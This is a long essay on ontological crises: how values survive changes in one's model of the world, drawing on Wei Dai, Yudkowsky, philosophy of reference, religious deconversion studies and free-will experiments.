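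Dai couldn't see what m could be, since it would have to accept any possible state of the world. The reader thought a preference could be well defined before anyone could describe m formally, just as a complicated mathematical definition can cover details nobody has thought about. For example, the definition of a prime number determines whether an enormous number is prime even if nobody has checked.

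The comparison with mathematics assumes that the definition is complete, which Dai questioned. A brain makes no map of a world that doesn't contain it. One could ask what the brain would think if someone described that world to it, but the answer may depend on the description.

Taking the process literally also gives bad results in ordinary worlds. Suppose someone wants her brother to be happy, and he is very good at hiding his misery. Her map shows a happy brother, so v(m(w)) is as high as if he were happy. She would hardly agree that this is what she wanted. To avoid this, m would have to be an improved process that detects his misery, and somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement.

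Coexistence makes the problem harder, because one brain can produce more than one map. A professor may classify a petunia as lifeless when she has half a second to answer, and correct herself when she has five. If her hurry counts as part of the state of the world, each judgement is still a definite function of w, but nothing in the formula identifies either the hurried judgement or the considered one as her values. Most people would choose the considered one, and they'd probably be right. Biology supports the considered answer about what is alive, but a considered answer about pain or the self would need similar support, and Dai doubted whether anything provides it.

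### Hidden toys

The reader who used infants to support the capacity view described how a baby might learn from a spoon that objects still exist when out of sight (object permanence). At first the baby sees a silver patch that holds together as it moves. Then the baby learns which features appear together as the patch turns, and eventually where the spoon will be when something hides it. The reader suggested that the baby's values need not change if the brain's reward system takes predicted states of the world as its input and can accept them from a model with or without permanent objects.

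The example is weaker than it once seemed, because babies may not go through so large a change. Babies under about seven months don't reach for a toy hidden under a blanket. But Scientific American's *Reaching in the Dark* reports that in experiments that measure only where babies look, those as young as two and a half months seem to know that hidden objects still exist. Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023) argues more generally that human knowledge begins with six early-emerging systems of core knowledge, each for its own domain. If infants start with a basic grasp of objects, they may never have to transfer their values from a view of the world without lasting objects.

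If the change does happen, a reward system that accepts any predicted state will never crash with a domain error, as the coin robot did, but it can still give the wrong answer. The corridor robot had a utility for every cell, yet it went to the fourth when its makers may have wanted the third. A baby is in an easier position because it can recognise much of what it wants, such as milk and warmth, by taste or touch, whatever it believes about objects. The robot can always recognise the right end of the corridor in much the same way, but an adult who cares about not causing pain to others has no sensor that detects their pain.

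### How to measure value instead

All the experiments on coexistence measured what people judge to be true and how quickly. None required participants to give anything up for a plant or an atom. The professors' values may therefore have changed completely to fit the biology they had learned, while their reactions lagged behind. Or their values may have remained attached to the old concepts, as Dai supposed, and the biology may have affected only their answers to biological questions.

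Rissman and Liu (2025), in *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid*, come closest to connecting the two. They tested 169 English-speaking Americans twice on which things are alive, and calculated how much better each person's judgements were for animals than for plants. The gaps in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. So people differ reliably in the size of this gap, which counts against the idea that everyone settles into the new concept in the same way. The test results also predicted attitudes, such as whether people thought that humans have the right to extract natural resources.

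This correlation links a concept to something like a value, but it can't show which came first. Growing up around forests may lead people both to think of plants as more alive and to want to protect them. Rissman and Liu say researchers still need to work out how environment and culture contribute.

A better test would change people's concepts and see whether their choices change too. Coral would be a convenient subject, since it looks like a plant or a rock but is an animal. Researchers could recruit people who don't know this and ask them to divide real money between protecting a reef, a wood and a colony of seals. A random half would then get a tutorial on coral like the one Shtulman and Young used, while the others learned something irrelevant. Everyone would divide the money again a few weeks later. If Dai is right, the tutorial should change what people say about coral much more than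 how much they give to the reef. If people carry their values into new concepts, those who favour the seals because they are animals should now give more to the reef.

The researchers would also have to ask people for their reasons, because someone who gives to a reef for its beauty has no cause to change anything. They would have to show people their earlier and later choices side by side and ask which they stand by. Even a clear shift towards the reef would be only one case, in which coral moves from one familiar category to another. Evidence of a general method would require the same people to make similar adjustments with quite different concepts, including some whose answer isn't in any textbook.

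## Warmth as moving particles: should a value survive the discovery?

An experiment with coral could show whether people who learn some biology change what they give to a reef, but not whether they should. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute and did much to popularise the idea of Friendly AI, addressed that second question in a 2016 article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. *Rescuing the utility function* argues that learning what a thing is made of should not, by default, change how much one values it. To rescue a value is to keep valuing something after learning that it is made of parts, or isn't quite what one thought.

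Yudkowsky took his model from astronomy, where a new theory must "save the phenomena", or account for what people have already seen. An astronomer who puts the sun at the centre still has to explain why it appears to rise every morning. Yudkowsky similarly wanted new theories about what things are made of to leave old values in place. The comparison is a little generous to him, since anyone can check a theory of the sunrise by observation, but there is no such check on a value.

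### A species that values warmth

Suppose a species values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world to be warm and wouldn't settle for merely feeling warm, just as most people want their friends to be happy and wouldn't settle for falsely believing that they are. Then scientists propose that heat is the disordered motion of particles. One member of the species pictures many tiny objects bumping into each other. However fast she imagines them moving, the picture gives her no feeling of warmth, so she rejects the theory. Later the scientists prove it.

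She might now despair. Physics has no basic ingredient called heat, only particles with no temperature of their own, and it seems to her that she has always mistaken fast motion for heat. Or she might conclude that heat is made up of moving particles, and that the warm water in front of her contains as much heat as it ever did.

Yudkowsky recommends the second reaction. He argues that feelings attach automatically to the concepts people are born with. Warmth is one of these concepts and moving particles are not, so she feels nothing when she pictures the particles. Her lack of feeling comes from how her brain works, and it gives her no reason to think that the heat has gone.

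He then looks at the sentence "there is no such thing as heat", which goes further than the physics. Physicists have found only that heat isn't one of the basic ingredients of the world. That gives her reason to despair only if she also assumes something like "only basic heat is worth having". This is a claim about value, and no experiment supports it. It is also a strange demand, because nobody had reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the concepts that evolution gave people. Someone who valued only basic things would probably have been disappointed whatever the physicists found.

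This leads to the rule that when X turns out to consist of Y, one should feel about Y as one felt about X, unless some other consideration intervenes. People can't rewire their feelings, so Yudkowsky suggests that whenever they picture the particles, they should also picture warmth. He denies that this is self-deception. Nobody feels cheated on learning that a sock is only woven threads, because anyone can see how the threads make up the sock. Heat takes more effort, but one can still imagine fast particles passing on their motion to slower ones, or shaking a piece of ice apart. It is much harder to imagine how a brain makes up a mind, so the rule may feel like a blind instruction in that case, but Yudkowsky thinks the same argument applies.

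The point about the hidden value claim seems right, and it removes much of the gloom about science. The argument is weaker when it moves from socks to minds. People also confirm that they have found the right Y by understanding how it makes up X. When nobody understands this, the rule may still be good advice, but people can more easily assign X's value to the wrong thing.

The new description of a valued thing also has to be specific enough to pick out what people value. In 1797 the chemist Smithson Tennant burned diamonds and showed that they are made of the same substance as charcoal. People went on prizing diamonds but didn't start prizing charcoal. The value must therefore carry over to carbon in a certain arrangement. Similarly, warmth must be described as disordered motion, since a cold wind is moving particles too.

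### Three agents

Why shouldn't someone who learns that warmth is moving particles stop caring about it? Yudkowsky compares three agents. A confused agent has feelings about warmth but none about particles, knows something is wrong, and wants to sort it out. An indifferent agent has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. A heat-valuing agent feels about disordered motion the way people feel about warmth.

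The indifferent agent and the heat-valuing agent are both consistent. Each approves of its own values, and neither could argue the other out of them. So the confused agent can't use consistency to decide which of them to become, as Yudkowsky admits. He appeals instead to the intuitions that human beings, who are confused agents, already have. He suggests that it doesn't seem especially sensible to end up as an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere.

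This is a fair appeal against losing all one's values at once, but it is weaker against losing just one, since a person who stopped caring about warmth could still care about friends and music. Yudkowsky also concedes that "should" may itself need rescuing, in which case his advice relies on the concept it is meant to repair. He replies that, by the repaired concept, we should still have made the repair, so the reasoning is circular but consistent. But the indifferent agent could approve of its own standards in the same way, so the argument rests on its intuitive appeal alone.

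He finds it somewhat comforting that people can't edit their own minds. Someone who has talked himself into indifference still has the old feelings and may start to care again.

A commenter on Arbital objected that the heat people feel is basic and disordered motion is only a model of it. The commenter found it odd that the ontology keeps changing while the native concept stays the same. The experiments on coexistence give this some support. People who still think about warmth as they always did may have nothing to rescue, as long as they can get clear answers from the native concept.

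### Chili peppers and a fluid that never existed

Suppose the species had always valued the heat of a chili pepper and the heat of a fire as the same warmth, then discovered that particles move fast in the fire but no faster in the pepper than in a cucumber. Yudkowsky describes two possible responses but doesn't say how to choose between them. The species might decide that there are two physical kinds of valuable warmth and that both inherit the old value. Or the discovery might change how they feel about peppers, in which case it is no longer obvious which things should inherit which values.

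A third candidate comes from human biology. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chili peppers hot, activates the same nerve-cell receptor as painfully high temperatures. So peppers and fires do share something physical, but it is in the nerves of whoever touches them. A species that wanted the world to be warm would have reason to reject this answer, while one that had mostly wanted the tingle might accept it. The default rule doesn't settle the choice, because "X turns out to consist of Y" is no longer true of any single Y.

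In another variant, a member of the species accepts the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and concludes that this fluid is what makes warm things good. When scientists find that caloric doesn't exist, she could look for the nearest thing to it, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky thinks she would do better to return to how she felt about warmth before the theory and start again from there. A reader of Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) made a similar distinction, writing that it is far harder to learn that something isn't real than that it isn't fundamental.

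How far back one should go is less clear. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that property is made of atoms, and that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could give up ownership, or go back to her bare feelings about effort and reward. But her theory of property never depended on a false belief about atoms, so she can also keep it and say that she owns a changing collection of atoms.

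Yudkowsky gives an argument against unwinding every theory that grew from a false belief. Babies are not born believing that all thinking beings have rights, and people came to believe it partly because they thought God had created human souls equal. If that belief about souls was a mistake, unwinding everything that grew from it might mean losing the belief in rights too. Yudkowsky leaves open which explicit theories to rescue and thinks several policies look reasonable.

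### What "water" meant before chemistry

Philosophers of language have studied what makes an identification of the form "X is Y" true. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (from lectures given in 1970), and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), argued that a word can refer to something whose nature nobody yet knows. In 1750 no one had heard of H2O, but people used "water" for whatever was the same kind of stuff as that in rivers and lakes. That stuff was H2O, so the word already referred to it.

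Putnam imagined a distant planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. He thought a traveller who called it water in 1750 would have been wrong, even though no one could have shown it at the time. Kripke used heat as one of his examples. People identify heat by a sensation, but the word refers to whatever produces that sensation, which is the motion of molecules.

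If that is right, the species already valued molecular motion before the scientists discovered that warmth consists of it, so no translation map is needed. This is a more careful version of the claim by one of Dai's readers that people's values were about the real world from the start.

The account works well when there is one underlying kind to find. Putnam himself pointed out that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people who learned this went on using the word for both. "Warmth" likewise covers things with different underlying causes in peppers and fires. What a word refers to can also differ from what people care about. In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt found that people estimated tea to contain more H2O than swamp water does, yet called only the swamp water "water". They seemed to care partly about where the liquid came from and what it was for. Kripke thought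 that pain differs from heat, because heat can exist without anyone feeling it and pain cannot.

David Lewis approached identification from the role that a thing plays. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he proposed to collect what people believe about a thing and treat the whole collection as its definition. Write R(x) for "x melts ice, flows from hotter things to cooler ones, and causes the sensation of warmth". Then

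heat = the x such that R(x).

Suppose "heat" means whatever fills a certain role, R. If physicists find that disordered molecular motion fills R, it follows logically that heat is disordered molecular motion, without an extra rule to connect the two. Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), extended this method to moral words. He took "right" to mean whatever fills the role that rightness has in mature folk morality, the moral beliefs that people would reach after enough debate.

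The definition includes the word "the", so it works only if exactly one thing fills the role. The philosopher Hartry Field described a case in 1973 where that fails. Newton held that an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. In relativity, no single quantity meets both conditions. Relativistic mass, which grows with speed, gives the right momentum but differs between observers. Rest mass is the same for every observer but gives the wrong momentum. Field concluded that there was no fact about which of the two Newton had meant. This isn't a problem for physicists, who can define both quantities and calculate with either, but a species that valued mass would have to choose which one to value.

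Lewis at first held that a word with several equally good candidate referents names nothing, and later preferred to say that its reference is indeterminate. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he allowed that nothing may perfectly deserve the name "value", though some things deserve it imperfectly. He thought it was mostly a matter of temperament whether to say that, strictly speaking, there are no values or that, loosely speaking, there are. Yudkowsky's confused agent is in a very similar position. Jackson's method leaves less to temperament if debate would bring people to the same morality. If it wouldn't, different groups may mean different things by "right".

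### Too few translations or too many

Dai had already raised the possibility that the indifferent agent is right. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, he asked what was wrong with saying that the problem has no solution, in which case people may be able to do little better than the coin robot that crashed. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they will accept a translation of their values only if it is principled enough. But their everyday model of the world is a hodgepodge put together by evolution, and there may be no sufficiently principled way to translate values out of it. Dai suggested that if other approaches to moral philosophy also failed, nihilism would be a legitimate response, though he allowed that nihilistic feelings might be premature.

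One reader answered that the problem has far too many solutions. A vast number of utility functions over particles would have the robot still collect coins in the sort of house it was built for, and they differ only about situations it has never met. Each further requirement rules out some of these functions, but the reader saw no point at which none would be left. He jokingly named one exception, the requirement that the translation be the only possible one.

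The joke comes close to what Dai was asking for, which was a translation that wasn't arbitrary. If a thousand translations satisfy every demand equally well, picking one looks arbitrary. The reader showed that the robot needn't crash, but that doesn't answer Dai's worry, so they could both be right.

Even so, nihilism doesn't follow. If every acceptable translation counts torturing a person as bad, keeping that judgement isn't arbitrary, because it doesn't depend on which translation one picks. Only the judgements on which the translations differ are in doubt. Another of Dai's readers held roughly this position, calling himself an old-fashioned humanist about the people of 2012 and a nihilist only about the paradoxes of copied and altered minds. That seems reasonable, but it gives no guidance in the cases Dai cared about, because the translations differ in almost all of them.

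Some of the gaps exist before any translation. In a follow-up, *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai observed that people's values seem only partly defined even in their own everyday ontology. When the number of people at stake becomes large enough, he no longer knows what he values. Even a perfect map from particles to people would leave this gap in place.

### A present that depends on how fast one is moving

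In 2018 Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, tried to construct an ontological crisis that he would not know how to resolve. In his scenario, a programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms gives a powerful AI a simple version of the person-affecting view, on which only people who exist now matter. McCluskey notes that the view's more sophisticated defenders don't hold this version. The AI accepts changes to its ethics only from the programmer, who then dies. Later, people from Earth settle other galaxies, and the AI has to decide which of them exist now, using a model of the universe that works like relativity.

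For Newton, "now" was the same everywhere. In relativity, observers who move differently disagree about which distant events are happening now. At everyday speeds, they disagree by about v × d / c², where v is their relative speed along the line to the distant place, d is the distance and c is the speed of light. For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, a relative speed of 30 kilometres a second, about the speed of the earth in its orbit, makes a difference of 250 years. Two copies of the AI could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a distant person matters yet. Even the earth's rotation shifts "now" in that galaxy by up to about four years in each direction every day, so people there could repeatedly start and stop mattering.

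McCluskey lists six ways in which the AI might settle the question:

| Who matters | What is awkward about it |
|---|---|
| People already born, by the time of the AI's own frame of reference | The answer changes with the AI's motion |
| People already born, by the time of one standard frame | The choice of frame looks arbitrary, and many frames may behave oddly |
| People whose birth the AI could in principle have observed | Few people hold the person-affecting view for this reason |
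| People whose birth the AI can no longer affect | The AI may have to care about astronomical numbers of distant descendants |
| Everyone, whenever they are born | The AI has exchanged its programmer's ethics for a morality it takes to be objective |
| Whoever the programmer would have counted if he had given up the view | The AI has to guess, and nobody controls the result |

McCluskey thinks an AI that looked only for the closest match to the programmer's criterion would use its own frame, and that the other options suit an AI that cares why the programmer chose the criterion. He would prefer the last option if the programmer would really have abandoned his own view, but he stipulates that the programmer would reasonably have kept to another. All six options seem somewhat counterintuitive to McCluskey, though he doesn't claim that any of them is wrong.

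Yudkowsky's default helps little here, because a shared present doesn't turn out to consist of anything. The old concept did at least two things. It gave everyone the same present, and it separated what was settled from what one could still influence. A standard frame preserves the shared time, and the rule about births the AI can no longer affect preserves the link to influence. The standard frame may be less arbitrary than McCluskey feared, since cosmologists already use a common time based on the average motion of matter in the universe. But they use it because it simplifies their equations, which is hardly a reason to let it decide when a person starts to matter.

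Yudkowsky also suggests testing a rescue by asking what one would think if one had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested panicking about it. For warmth, this test gives the same result as the default. For the distant galaxies it may not, since someone who grew up with relativity would perhaps never have thought that only present people matter. If so, the test favours dropping the value that the default was supposed to save.

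McCluskey designed his scenario to be hard, and he disapproves of the person-affecting view anyway, so we can't use the scenario to judge how often such cases arise. His own reaction may be more useful evidence. He finds it mind-boggling to sort people into real and unreal by a time coordinate when he thinks in terms of relativity, but he can switch back to Newton's model and find the same idea intuitively reasonable. Like the biology professors who hesitated over plants, he has both sets of concepts, and in his case the values that seem reasonable depend on which set he uses.

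### Advice or description

Yudkowsky explicitly recommends rescue but doesn't claim that people generally do it. Some of their behavior looks like rescue, since they kept prizing diamonds after Tennant's experiment and enjoy sunsets while knowing that the earth is turning. But like the man who could still eat apples after learning about atoms, they may never have translated their values into new terms.

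The rule also differs from the kind of procedure de Blanc hoped to find in people. It takes as input the statement that X consists of Y, which is missing in the hard cases. De Blanc's own algorithm does search for the counterpart of each state, but it doesn't test whether that counterpart deserves the old value. An AI's designers would need a method for both tasks, and the advice to rescue by default covers only part of the second.

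One reader's story in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* comes close to a real instance. He had been depressed for about two weeks and saw no point in existing, until he realised that he had stopped believing the universe has a meaning. He then reasoned that he cares about things because his genes and atoms happen to be arranged in a way that cares. This was enough for him, and he reported that he now loved life and was better off than before. In effect, he rejected the idea that only a meaning built into the universe could make anything worth caring about. Another reader in the same discussion said that nihilism does occasionally drive people mad, so the same discovery doesn't affect everyone the same way. The first reader also recovered his values without working out which arrangements of atoms count as a life going well, which Dai thought nobody knew how to do.

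## Losing God and doubting free will

LessWrong's example of a human ontological crisis is a believer who loses faith in God and may find that her old goals seem obsolete or even nonsensical. Wei Dai didn't think this was a real ontological crisis, or at least not a severe one. A believer's everyday world model contains gods, the self, other people and dumb matter, and an atheist's contains all of these except the gods. Dai treated the atheist's model as a special case of the believer's, with the number of gods set to zero. The two models look almost the same when compared with a model of the world as particles.

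By de Blanc's definitions, a believer who can imagine a world without God already has such worlds in the domain of her utility function, whereas the coin robot's utility function didn't cover its new model. She may think those worlds bleak, but her values apply to them. When she loses her faith, she learns which kind of world she lives in, much as the robot might learn that there are no coins in the house.

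This seems right if God is just one more person in her model. But a believer may also think that every human being is an immortal soul and that her dead mother is waiting for her. If she loses those beliefs too, her idea of other people changes, and Dai's comparison assumes that it doesn't.

### A believer with only one value

One of Dai's readers thought losing God caused trouble because so much of a believer's morality had depended on God. Suppose a believer gives God's displeasure absolute priority, so that she considers other bad things only when two choices would displease God equally. Almost every choice has some small chance of displeasing God, so in practice the other things never affect what she chooses. If she then drops God from her model, she has to make every choice using considerations she has always ignored. Or suppose she derives all her moral beliefs from the principle that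 we ought to do what God wants, so that she has no principles left once she drops God.

Dai doubted that anyone gives absolute priority to avoiding God's displeasure. Religious people often break what they take to be God's commands, which they wouldn't do if avoiding his displeasure outweighed everything else. He added that a person with this priority would go on acting as if God existed even after losing her faith. Someone who reasons by probabilities can't rule God out completely, so even a tiny chance of displeasing him would decide what she did.

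As for the single principle, Dai suspected that people profess it to signal something to others, while their actual values are closer to a sum:

U(w) = a·G(w) + V(w)

Here w is a state of the world, G is how pleased God is with it, a is how much the believer cares about that, and V covers everything else she values. If she stops believing, the first term no longer affects her choices and she relies only on V, which was already guiding her to some extent.

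Dai gave no evidence for this, but developmental psychologists already had some. In 1993 Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel reported asking children from devout Christian and Jewish communities whether certain acts would be all right if God had made no rule against them. The children tended to say that breaking a religious rule, such as the one against working on the Sabbath, would then be fine, but that hitting or stealing would still be wrong. So even devout children based only some of their judgments on God's will. However, they were answering a hypothetical question and had not lost their belief in God.

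The reader who raised the objection also suggested that the former believer could do what God would want if God existed, which is no more incoherent than taking a fictional character as a role model. This works when the character is clearly enough defined. Scripture gives a fairly clear answer about theft, but people reading the same scripture disagree about contraception, and a former believer can't hope that God will settle it.

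### When everything was for the ancestors

A similar case came up in the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth's essay about making an AI's goals refer to the things people care about, even if those things exist only in people's models of the world. Commenters discussed people who care about the happiness of ghosts. One commenter saw no crisis, because he wants ghosts to be happy if they exist, and he can want this while believing that they don't.

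Another commenter then made the case harder. Suppose a belief system justifies almost everything as a way of making one's ancestors happy, and assumes that the ancestors are still around to be happy or sad. Imagine a woman in such a society who shares her harvest with her cousins, tends the family graves and refuses to sell her grandfather's field. If she stops believing that her ancestors still exist, the commenter thought she might be tempted by any of four responses:

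1. She gives up whatever she valued for the ancestors' sake and pursues only the few things she valued for other reasons.
2. She values all the same things, but no longer because of the ancestors.
3. She values all the same things and still thinks of them as making the ancestors happy, in a more abstract sense that doesn't require them to be around.
4. She values mostly the same things, but changes her mind where ancestor worship had really distorted her view of what is valuable.

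Under the first response, she may stop sharing her harvest. Under the second or third, she keeps the field, and under the fourth, she might share the harvest and sell the field. Wanting ghosts to be happy if there are any doesn't help her decide about the field, because she now thinks there are none.

The fourth response sounds the most sensible, but it requires her to know which of her values came from the belief and which the belief only justified. She may have loved her cousins anyway and mentioned the ancestors only when someone asked why. Dai's answer about God assumes that most religious justifications are harmless in this way. Even if he is right, the woman has no obvious way to find the exceptions.

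### What people keep after leaving religion

If Dai is right, people who leave a religion should keep most of their values. *Religious Residue* (Van Tongeren et al., 2021) compared currently, formerly and never religious people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. The paper uses "residue" for what persists after someone stops identifying as religious.

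The first study described in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) included just over 3,000 people from the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom were formerly religious. Participants rated their own helpfulness and answered questions about whether they wanted everyone in a group to do well. In all three places, currently religious people scored highest, followed by formerly religious people and then people who had never been religious.

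People may flatter themselves on such questions, so the second study let 1,626 participants from the same places donate part of their payment to Save the Children and volunteer between five and fifteen minutes for another survey. Formerly religious people donated less than currently religious people but more than those who had never been religious. The pattern was less clear for volunteering. Among those who volunteered, currently religious people offered more minutes than either of the other groups.

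Dai's sum can explain why people might give less after losing their faith, because they no longer give to please God. It doesn't explain why they still give more than people who never had a faith, since both groups should be acting on V alone. Religious life may have shaped V itself, perhaps by making generosity a habit or part of how people see themselves. If so, the value that the belief helped to produce can persist without it.

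There are less interesting explanations. Young points out that people in the study had just answered questions about their religious identity, which may have reminded the religious and formerly religious groups to be generous. Van Tongeren thought this unlikely to matter because the participants had answered many other questions too.

Comparing different people at one time also can't show what happens when a person loses faith, so the researchers used a New Zealand survey that followed registered voters between 2009 and 2017. In any given year, participants were much more likely to lose their religion and keep volunteering than to lose it and stop. That alone isn't strong evidence of residue, because most volunteers may continue from one year to the next whatever happens to their beliefs. It is more useful to compare volunteers who lost their religion with those who kept it. If both groups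 stopped volunteering equally often, losing religion made no difference to volunteering. That would fit residue, but it would fit equally well with a value that had never depended on religion.

People can also leave a religion while still believing in God. An article by the John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on religion, quotes Van Tongeren on Americans who stopped calling themselves evangelicals around the 2016 election but may not have privately stopped believing in God. Others leave because they no longer follow the rules. If such people are generous after leaving, they may still believe in God.

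Later work suggests that some religious attitudes can outlast both membership and explicit belief. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) examines the more negative religious beliefs that linger in people who have left religion, which earlier research on religious residue had mostly neglected. Will Gervais and colleagues found that even atheists in largely nonreligious societies intuitively preferred religious belief to atheism, according to the summary reprinted in *Belief in belief, like religion, is a cross-cultural human universal* (Bownds, 2025). This resembles how old concepts coexist with new ones in people who learn science. But atheists can pick up a good opinion of religion from the society around them, so the result doesn't show that they still half believe in God.

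### Three answers about free will

Many people think praise and blame require a freedom that no merely physical thing could have. The reader who asked Dai what counts as success had three responses in mind. Some people deny that they are physical systems. Others revise their idea of free will so that a physical system can have it. A third group concludes that nobody has free will and that the concept was always confused.

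Philosophers have had longer than most people to think about it. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the largest recent poll of philosophers' opinions, the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 took part. They invited the regular staff of philosophy departments above a minimum size in six mainly English-speaking countries, and only philosophers who publish in English elsewhere. The survey had 100 questions; 40 went to everyone and the rest to smaller groups. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and the published percentages combine the two. Respondents could also choose more than one view or reject the question.

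| View of free will | Share in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Compatibilism: people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do | 59% |
| Libertarianism: people are free, and determinism is false | 19% |
| No free will | 11% |

These views match the reader's three responses only roughly, because some libertarians accept that people are entirely physical and deny only that physics fixes what people will do. A smaller PhilPapers survey in 2009 also found 59% for compatibilism, so the experts show little sign of converging. Fewer than a quarter of those invited answered the 2020 survey, and the sample poorly represents philosophers who work in languages other than English.

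Majority support doesn't make compatibilism a success either. The revised concept of free will has to serve the purposes people had for the old one, and they disagree about what those were. Compatibilism works well for telling a deliberate insult from an accident, but it may not support the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in some ultimate sense.

Simply dropping the concept of free will also leaves the belief in it unexplained. Yudkowsky observed in *Dissolving the Question* that someone can prove free will is impossible and still not know what goes on in the head of a person who thinks they have it. Without knowing that, it is hard to say which values depended on the concept.

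### Resentment and gratitude

P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that the most important of these values don't depend on a theory of free will. If a man treads on someone's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt is a reason to resent him. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show each other.

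People already have reasons for withholding resentment. Someone who steps on another person's hand may not have seen it, or may have been pushed. If he is a small child or seriously deranged, others will try to manage or treat him and won't take offence. Determinism supplies none of these reasons. Even if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, it doesn't follow that nobody ever acts out of contempt, or that everyone is deranged.

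Strawson then considered whether people should give up the reactive attitudes anyway. He doubted that they could, because ordinary human relationships largely consist of them. If people did have the choice, he thought they should base it on what human life would gain or lose, which the truth of determinism doesn't settle. If he is right, resentment is still defined after people learn physics, so they don't need to translate it into new terms.

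Derk Pereboom, the best-known defender of the view that people lack the free will needed for moral responsibility, replied in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) that determinism can supply a new reason to excuse people. He imagined four versions of a case in which a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his upbringing gave him the same character before he could resist it. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility in all four, since he acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first, and that no difference between one version and the next is big enough to make him responsible.

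Michael McKenna, a compatibilist, replied in 2008 by reversing the argument. If an ordinary person in a deterministic world may be responsible, and the differences between the cases don't matter, then perhaps the controlled Plum is responsible too. Most people will find that hard to believe, but Pereboom also needs them to distrust an intuition, that ordinary people are responsible. The argument therefore depends on which of the two intuitions they would give up first.

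Pereboom thinks people can stop believing in free will and still keep some of what Strawson cared about. He would replace resentment, which implies that the wrongdoer deserves blame, with sorrow or moral disappointment. Gratitude partly implies that the other person deserves credit, but it also includes joy at what they did, which he would keep. He thinks love doesn't require desert at all. He concedes that people can't avoid all anger, though they can refuse to act on it.

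In effect, Pereboom divides each attitude and keeps the parts that don't need free will. This is more careful than keeping all of gratitude or rejecting it entirely. He is also proposing how people ought to change, and the proposal could be a good one even if hardly anybody has followed it. Strawson seems to have the better account of what most people do.

### Cheating after reading Francis Crick

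Philosophers have also disagreed about what would happen if people stopped believing in free will. Saul Smilansky feared it would undermine morality, while Pereboom and others hoped it would make people less vengeful. Vohs and Schooler ran the first experiments on the question in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008).

In one of them, 30 undergraduates read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read a claim that most scientists regard free will as an illusion, and the others read about consciousness with no mention of free will. The students then did 20 sums in their heads. The experimenters told them that a programming fault would display each answer unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to press it and work honestly. Those who had read the claim about free will let the answer appear about 14 times, compared with about 10 times for the others. But a student could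 "cheat" by doing nothing, so the passage may only have made people passive.

The second experiment, with 122 undergraduates, tested active cheating. Some students spent fifteen minutes considering statements in favour of determinism, others considered statements in favour of free will, and others read neutral facts about topics such as sugar cane. They then marked their own answers to 15 test problems, took a dollar for each correct one and shredded their answers. In two further groups, the experimenter marked the answers. The students who had read about determinism and paid themselves left with more money than the other four groups.

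Because of the shredding, Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each group of students had taken in total, and one or two dishonest people could have raised a group's average. In a version of the paper with corrected statistics, the overall difference among the five conditions falls just short of significance (p = 0.068), but the difference between the determinism condition and the other four is significant.

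Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, made five attempts with a total of about 2,500 participants. Reliably changing people's belief in free will was harder than earlier work had implied, and they found little support for the link with cheating. Another team thought the arguments might be too difficult and the questionnaire too crude, but improving both did not change the outcome.

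*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) then combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will lowered belief in it by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This is a small change. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people in the comparison groups believed in free will more strongly than the average person who had seen the arguments. The effect was smaller when researchers measured belief at the end of a session, so it may fade within the hour.

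It is unclear whether the arguments also made people behave worse. Antisocial behaviour rose by 0.33 standard deviations overall, but small studies produced most of this effect, and large ones tended to find none. This pattern often arises when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. After two standard corrections for it, the effect on antisocial behaviour fell to zero, as did the separate effects on cheating, conformity and punishment. A further test, based on how far the significant p-values fell below the usual threshold, gave no clear evidence for or against an effect.

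These experiments are evidence against the fear that reading one article about neuroscience makes people dishonest. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when someone permanently stops believing in free will, because most participants' beliefs hardly changed. The experiments also reduced belief that the mind is separate from the body about as much as belief in free will, so either shift could have caused any real change in behaviour.

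Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest another reason why the arguments affect moral judgement so little. When people judge a wrongdoer, they consider whether that person was able to choose, and their general belief in free will doesn't affect the judgement. As Strawson would have expected, someone can accept that the brain causes every action and still distinguish a thief from a man forced to steal at gunpoint.

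### Why behaviour might stay the same

When people behave the same after losing a belief, such as belief in God, they may have translated their values into terms that don't require the belief. Alternatively, their values may never have depended on it, or they may be keeping their new belief separate from how they act. Only translation would support the view that people can already resolve ontological crises.

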